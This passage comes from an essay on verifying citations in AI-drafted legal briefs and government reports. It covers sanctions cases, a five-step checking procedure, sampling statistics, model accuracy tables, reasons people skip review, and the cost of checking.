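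Damage to a lawyer's reputation can do far more harm than a fine. Calvert reports that a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned T. Michael Morgan, of the national firm Morgan & Morgan, in 2025 over motions that cited eight nonexistent cases. In May 2026, a Massachusetts judge refused to let him appear in a case there, partly because he had not shown that he had learned from his mistakes. A lawyer who works in many states has reason to fear such a refusal more than a $3,000 fine.

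Defective citations may also harm the client. In *Guerra Quezada v. United States*, decided in August 2026, the Fifth Circuit refused to consider a constitutional argument from two men who said they were US citizens. Their briefs cited nothing in the trial record, and the case citations were "systematically defective", ComplexDiscovery reports. The judges did not mention AI, and they took no action against the lawyer.

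Researchers could use the new state rules to gather better evidence. They could randomly sample filings made before and after June 15, 2026, in Florida and in a similar state that did not change its rules, and check every citation. If false citations fell faster in Florida, the rule would be a likely reason, since lawyers in both states have access to the same models. Counting only the cases that judges write about would not work, because a new rule also changes how closely judges check citations.

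## A checking procedure matched to the error rates

A duty to verify does not establish how much checking is enough. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed hallucinated material. He points out that the policy did not specify how much checking the tool and the task required.

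Known error rates suggest that anyone checking an AI-drafted regulation or government report should expect to find errors. In a report with 200 citations, about 13 would be fabricated at GPT-5.1's rate for legal drafts. Another 32 to 46 would lack full support at the 16–23% rate of the best systems tested.

### Five steps

1. Confirm that every source exists. A program looks up each name and number together in an official or publisher's record, and a person follows up whatever the program can't find. This catches fabricated citations, including a real number attached to the wrong name. A Google Scholar entry is not enough, because it can come from someone else's invented reference.

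2. Match every quotation by machine. A script compares the quoted words with the source, ignoring spacing and line breaks, which catches altered and invented quotations. A literal comparison is safer here than a language model. Claude Code missed 28% of the altered quotations in the LePhantomCite test, but a script with the right text can't overlook a changed word. If a quotation fails, someone has to read the source. Deleting the quotation marks, as the lawyer in *Leiske* did, only hides the problem.

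3. Have a person read the cited passage for every decisive citation. This catches real sources that don't support the claim. The reader should also look at the surrounding pages, since the passage may come from a dissent or depend on a condition that the report leaves out.

4. Confirm that the law or study is still current. For a law, this means the version in force on the relevant date. For a study, it means checking for a retraction or correction. Services like Shepard's can screen every case, but Shepard's showed a favorable mark beside the decision with the overruled abortion standard. For decisive citations, the reader should also ask whether the rule that the case applied still stands.

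5. Read a random sample of the remaining citations. This estimates how many unsupported citations are left.

Someone has to list the decisive citations before checking starts. It should not be the author, because every citation on the list means more work for the author. One way to make the list is to cross out each citation in turn and see which conclusions still have support without it. The references behind the HHS claim about abstinence would clearly belong on the list.

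The first two steps have the best evidence. In tests, the better checkers found nearly all invented cases, and a simple script was enough to check about 100 quotations per tool in the Spanish plume study. Evidence partly supports the third step, because software still marks some unsupported claims as supported, but limiting the step to decisive citations is a judgment about how much checking is worthwhile. The fourth addresses a documented failure, though no study has measured how many outdated citations such a check would catch. The fifth step's arithmetic is exact, but how many bad citations to tolerate is a judgment. Nobody appears to have tested the five steps together.

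None of the steps shows whether the model used the source, but that no longer matters once a person has confirmed that the current version of the source supports the claim.

### What a sample can establish

Suppose a document has *N* citations, *K* of them bad, and someone checks *n* chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains no bad citation is

$$
P(\text{none})=\binom{N-K}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}
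$$

If 10 of 200 citations are bad, a random sample of 51 has a 4.9% chance of including none of the bad ones. So if all 51 are good, the checker can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 10 of the 200 are bad. Stronger claims require much larger samples.

| Statement about the 200 citations | Checks needed, all good |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 are bad | 27 |
| Fewer than 10 are bad | 51 |
| Fewer than 5 are bad | 90 |
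| At most 1 is bad | 155 |
| None is bad | 190 |

If one of a document's 200 citations is bad, a reviewer must check 190 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. A random sample of 51 would miss it about three times in four. Sampling can estimate the overall quality of a document's citations, but it can't confirm that each decisive citation is sound, so a person has to check all the decisive ones.

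If 40 of the 200 citations are decisive, the sample comes from the other 160. Finding no errors in a sample of 49 would show, with the same confidence, that fewer than 8 of the 160 are bad.

At current error rates, though, most samples will contain errors. If 20 of 200 citations are bad, a sample of 51 will be clean only about once in 500 tries. The sample is therefore mainly useful for deciding whether a draft needs a full check. If one of the 51 is bad, the checker can conclude only that fewer than 17 of the 200 are bad. A cautious agency would then check the rest. It should set that rule before drawing the sample, so that nobody is tempted to keep drawing until they get a clean one.

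The calculation assumes that the checker recognizes every bad citation. If the checker catches only 80% of them, the chance that a document with 10 bad citations will appear clean rises from about 5% to 10%. The checker must also choose citations at random, without skipping sources behind a paywall, because the author may not have been able to read some of those either.

Sampling the citations in a finished document is sound because they form a list that anyone can count. Williams argues that statistical methods don't apply to a generated document, because it is a single piece of writing and not a sample of anything. He is right that a good result for one brief is little evidence about the tool's next one, but that doesn't rule out sampling within a brief. Like any check of citations, sampling misses omitted authorities.

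A court filing needs more than this, since courts expect lawyers to read every authority they rely on.

### The comparison with document review

Lawyers already use sampling to check software that helps them find relevant documents for a lawsuit. In the US, each side must hand over these documents, sometimes from a collection of millions. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label a small set of documents as relevant or not, and software uses those labels to classify the rest. A federal court first approved the method in a published opinion in 2012, in a case with more than three million documents.

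The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023) collects decisions on how to validate the results. Some courts have held that the duty to make a "reasonable inquiry" includes validation. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, the court required a random sample of the documents that a keyword search had left out and ordered that any relevant documents in the sample be given to the other side.

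Courts do not expect document review to be perfect. In *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*, the judge considered it reasonable that the software had found about 85% of the relevant documents, and rejected what amounted to a demand for 100%. Bauer (2018) writes that courts used to assume manual review was accurate, but that at least one had proposed requiring statistical validation of it too.

Document search and citation checking need different standards of success. A party that misses 15% of the relevant documents may have done enough, but a 15% error rate in a report with 200 citations means 30 bad ones. Missed documents are also often similar to ones the software found, whereas a decisive citation may be the only support for a rule. In another case in the primer, *In re Diisocyanates*, a court-appointed expert accepted rates of 74–89% but also looked at what kinds of documents the search had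 missed. He warned that an overall rate is weak evidence of whether a party has searched properly for rare documents.

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a low error rate can mislead. Three of its five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software. In the example, 100,000 of a million documents are relevant, and the software discards 900,000, of which only 5% are relevant. That 5% is 45,000 documents, so the review misses almost half of the relevant ones. Similarly, a report with 10 bad citations out of 200 has an error rate of 5%, but if all 10 are among its 40 decisive citations, the error rate for those is 25%.

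### Designs that make checking cheaper

A tool can save the reader time by quoting the words that support each claim. The clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, published in September 2026, measured how well 14 models do this on 222 questions. Eleven of them gave an exact quotation, allowing for small differences in formatting, for more than 90% of their claims.

| Model | Claims with a citation | Quotations that match the source | Claims fully supported by their quotations |
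|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 97.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 100% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 69.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 49.6% | 66.2% | 13.2% |

An exact quotation can fail to support a claim, usually because the model adds a detail that isn't in the quotation. One model quoted a guideline's statement that two statins are preferred for high-risk patients, but its claim also gave specific doses. Of the 401 claims that Claude Opus 5's quotations did not fully support, 347 had additions like this. In 40 others, the model made a recommendation sound stronger, for example by turning "should" into "must". In the rest, it applied a finding to too many people or presented an association as a cause.

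These small changes matter in a regulation, where replacing "may" with "must" turns a power into a duty. A quotation can also be exact but come from an outdated guideline. Machine matching therefore can't replace a human reader, though it helps the reader find what to check. When the researchers told the models to quote support for every point, most did better, but a gap remained.

In another design, software writes the references instead of the model. In Szeider's system, the model passes on only the identifier of the entry it has chosen, and software copies that entry directly into a file. This produced perfect references 82.7% of the time, compared with 47.1% when the model searched the same database and wrote the references itself. The gap arose mainly because the model left out details such as page numbers.

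Both versions picked the wrong paper about 15% of the time. The design ensures that a reference is real and accurate, but it may still be the wrong one, and readers may be less suspicious of a flawless reference. A legal drafting tool could work the same way, with the model choosing a case and the software printing its name, volume, page and year. That would prevent most fabricated citations and leave more time for reading.

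### Why people skip the check

A checking procedure works only if people carry it out. In a survey of more than 1,000 US workers, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it, according to Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026). A company that sells résumé software ran the survey, so the figure is only a rough guide.

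Time pressure is one cause of poor checking. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), an interview study of programmers at hackathons, found that people who preferred to review AI output in small pieces stopped doing so as the deadline approached. Some also worked in areas they didn't understand well enough to judge the output. An official finishing a report the night before publication may face both problems.

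Fluent writing may also make people less alert to errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that the *New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and reality. This example doesn't show that the fluency of the text was the cause.

The evidence about accountability is better. *When humans stop thinking*, a study by Le and Kunz accepted for publication in March 2026, reports six experiments with 1,370 participants. In the first, participants played employees of a marketing agency who had to approve or reject four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts were false. One said the shop was open around the clock, and the other offered free shipping on every order, although the client had set a $50 minimum. Some participants were told to check thoroughly and justify their decisions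 to a manager. Others were told that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look.

Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency, the tendency to skip validation. Each extra point raised the odds of approving the false opening hours by about 75% but had no significant effect on approval of the accurate posts. In a second experiment, with 160 retail employees, work experience made no significant difference. In a third, believing the AI had superior expertise did not significantly predict who approved a false email.

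These were role-playing exercises, and the main analysis used how accountable people said they felt, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two groups. Even so, three of the later results are useful for designing a check:

- Low accountability had its largest effect when the task was complex and the workload was high, so a long regulation should not reach its checker on the last day.
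- Complacent people were even less willing to check when they shared the task with others, so each citation needs one named checker.
- Complacency led to fewer errors when people answered for the result than when they answered for following a process.

The last result is a reason to be cautious about checklists, including the five steps above. The official in charge should be responsible for whether the citations are right, and completing a form should not excuse errors.

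### The hours, and whether they cancel the savings

*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that the time it takes to check a text depends on how new the material is, what evidence is available, how much the checker knows and what is at stake, as well as on the text's length. The estimate below is for a 200-citation report with 40 decisive citations and 50 quotations, and all the times are assumptions.

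| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | software finds 180 sources, and a person spends 10 minutes on each of the other 20 | 3.3 |
| Quotations | software matches 40, and a person spends 6 minutes on each of the other 10 | 1.0 |
| Decisive citations | 40 at 15 minutes | 10.0 |
| Current law or study | 200 at 1 minute | 3.3 |
| Sample | 49 at 10 minutes | 8.2 |
| Written record | 89 entries at 2 minutes | 3.0 |
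| Total | | 28.8 |

This comes to about $10,000 at $349 an hour, the lawyer's rate used in *Parthenon Law* (2026). A paralegal or librarian could do some of the work for less.

The total assumes that the sample is clean. If 40 of the 200 citations are bad, the sample almost certainly won't be clean, and someone will have to read everything. That takes 51 hours, and fixing 40 citations at half an hour each adds 20 more. The quality of the draft affects the total more than anything else, so a tool that makes fewer errors can be worth a much higher price.

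Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the more efficient AI makes a lawyer, the greater the need to verify its output by hand, so its net value is often negligible. He calls this a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that the paper offers no new evidence and that lawyers can choose tasks where AI helps.

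The available figures don't show whether AI saves time once its work has been checked and corrected. *Parthenon Law*, which describes an AI system for legal work, estimates that a typical matter takes a lawyer 12.6 hours and the system about ten minutes. By that estimate, the system saves time if checking and correcting its work takes less than about 12.4 hours. But both figures are rough, and the paper says the system is not accurate enough to work alone.

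*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) points out that when drafting becomes almost instant, checking takes up a larger share of the work even if it takes no more hours than before. A lawyer who spends nearly the whole day checking may feel that AI has saved nothing, although the job used to take a week.

Whether AI saves time depends largely on how long the author would have needed to find and read the sources. At 30 minutes each, 200 sources take 100 hours, so even the bad draft, at 71 hours, saves time. An expert who needs only 10 minutes per source would spend 33 hours, so the good draft saves almost no research time and the bad one takes more time than it saves. Yuvaraj's paradox is therefore most plausible for experts using unreliable tools. The comparison leaves out the time AI saves on writing and the checking that a human draft also needs, both of which favor AI.

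Williams lists other options for when a full check is impractical, including doing without the tool or using it only for the parts that someone can verify. An agency can also shorten the report by cutting minor claims along with their citations, which saves the time needed to check them. Removing only the citation leaves the reader with an unsupported claim, as in *Couvrette*.

### A record to publish with the document

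For each citation that a person has read, the agency should publish a short record. The *State Farm* citation would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | An agency must connect the facts it found to the choice it made. |
| Source | *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, 463 U.S. 29 (1983) |
| Passage | Page 43, "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", quoting *Burlington Truck Lines* |
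| Archived copy | Link to a saved copy of the opinion with page numbers |
| Checker | Name of the person who read the passage |
| Date | Day on which that person read it |

The passage saves the next reader from searching the whole source, and the checker's name makes one person accountable. The archived copy still works if the link breaks, and with the date it shows which version of a law the checker read. If copyright prevents the agency from publishing the copy, the agency can keep it on file and publish only the passage.

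The agency should also publish its list of decisive citations, the sample size and the number of errors found. Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers to write down their validation plan before a document review begins, and say that one page may be enough for a simple case.

No study shows that publishing such a record reduces errors, so recommending it is a judgment. The evidence on accountability and the survey of unemployment laws support it indirectly. In that survey, STARA's answers were easier to check than the attorneys' because STARA cited the statutes.

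The checker must copy the passage from the source itself, because a model asked to fill in the record could invent the passage, as ChatGPT invented the opinions in *Mata*.
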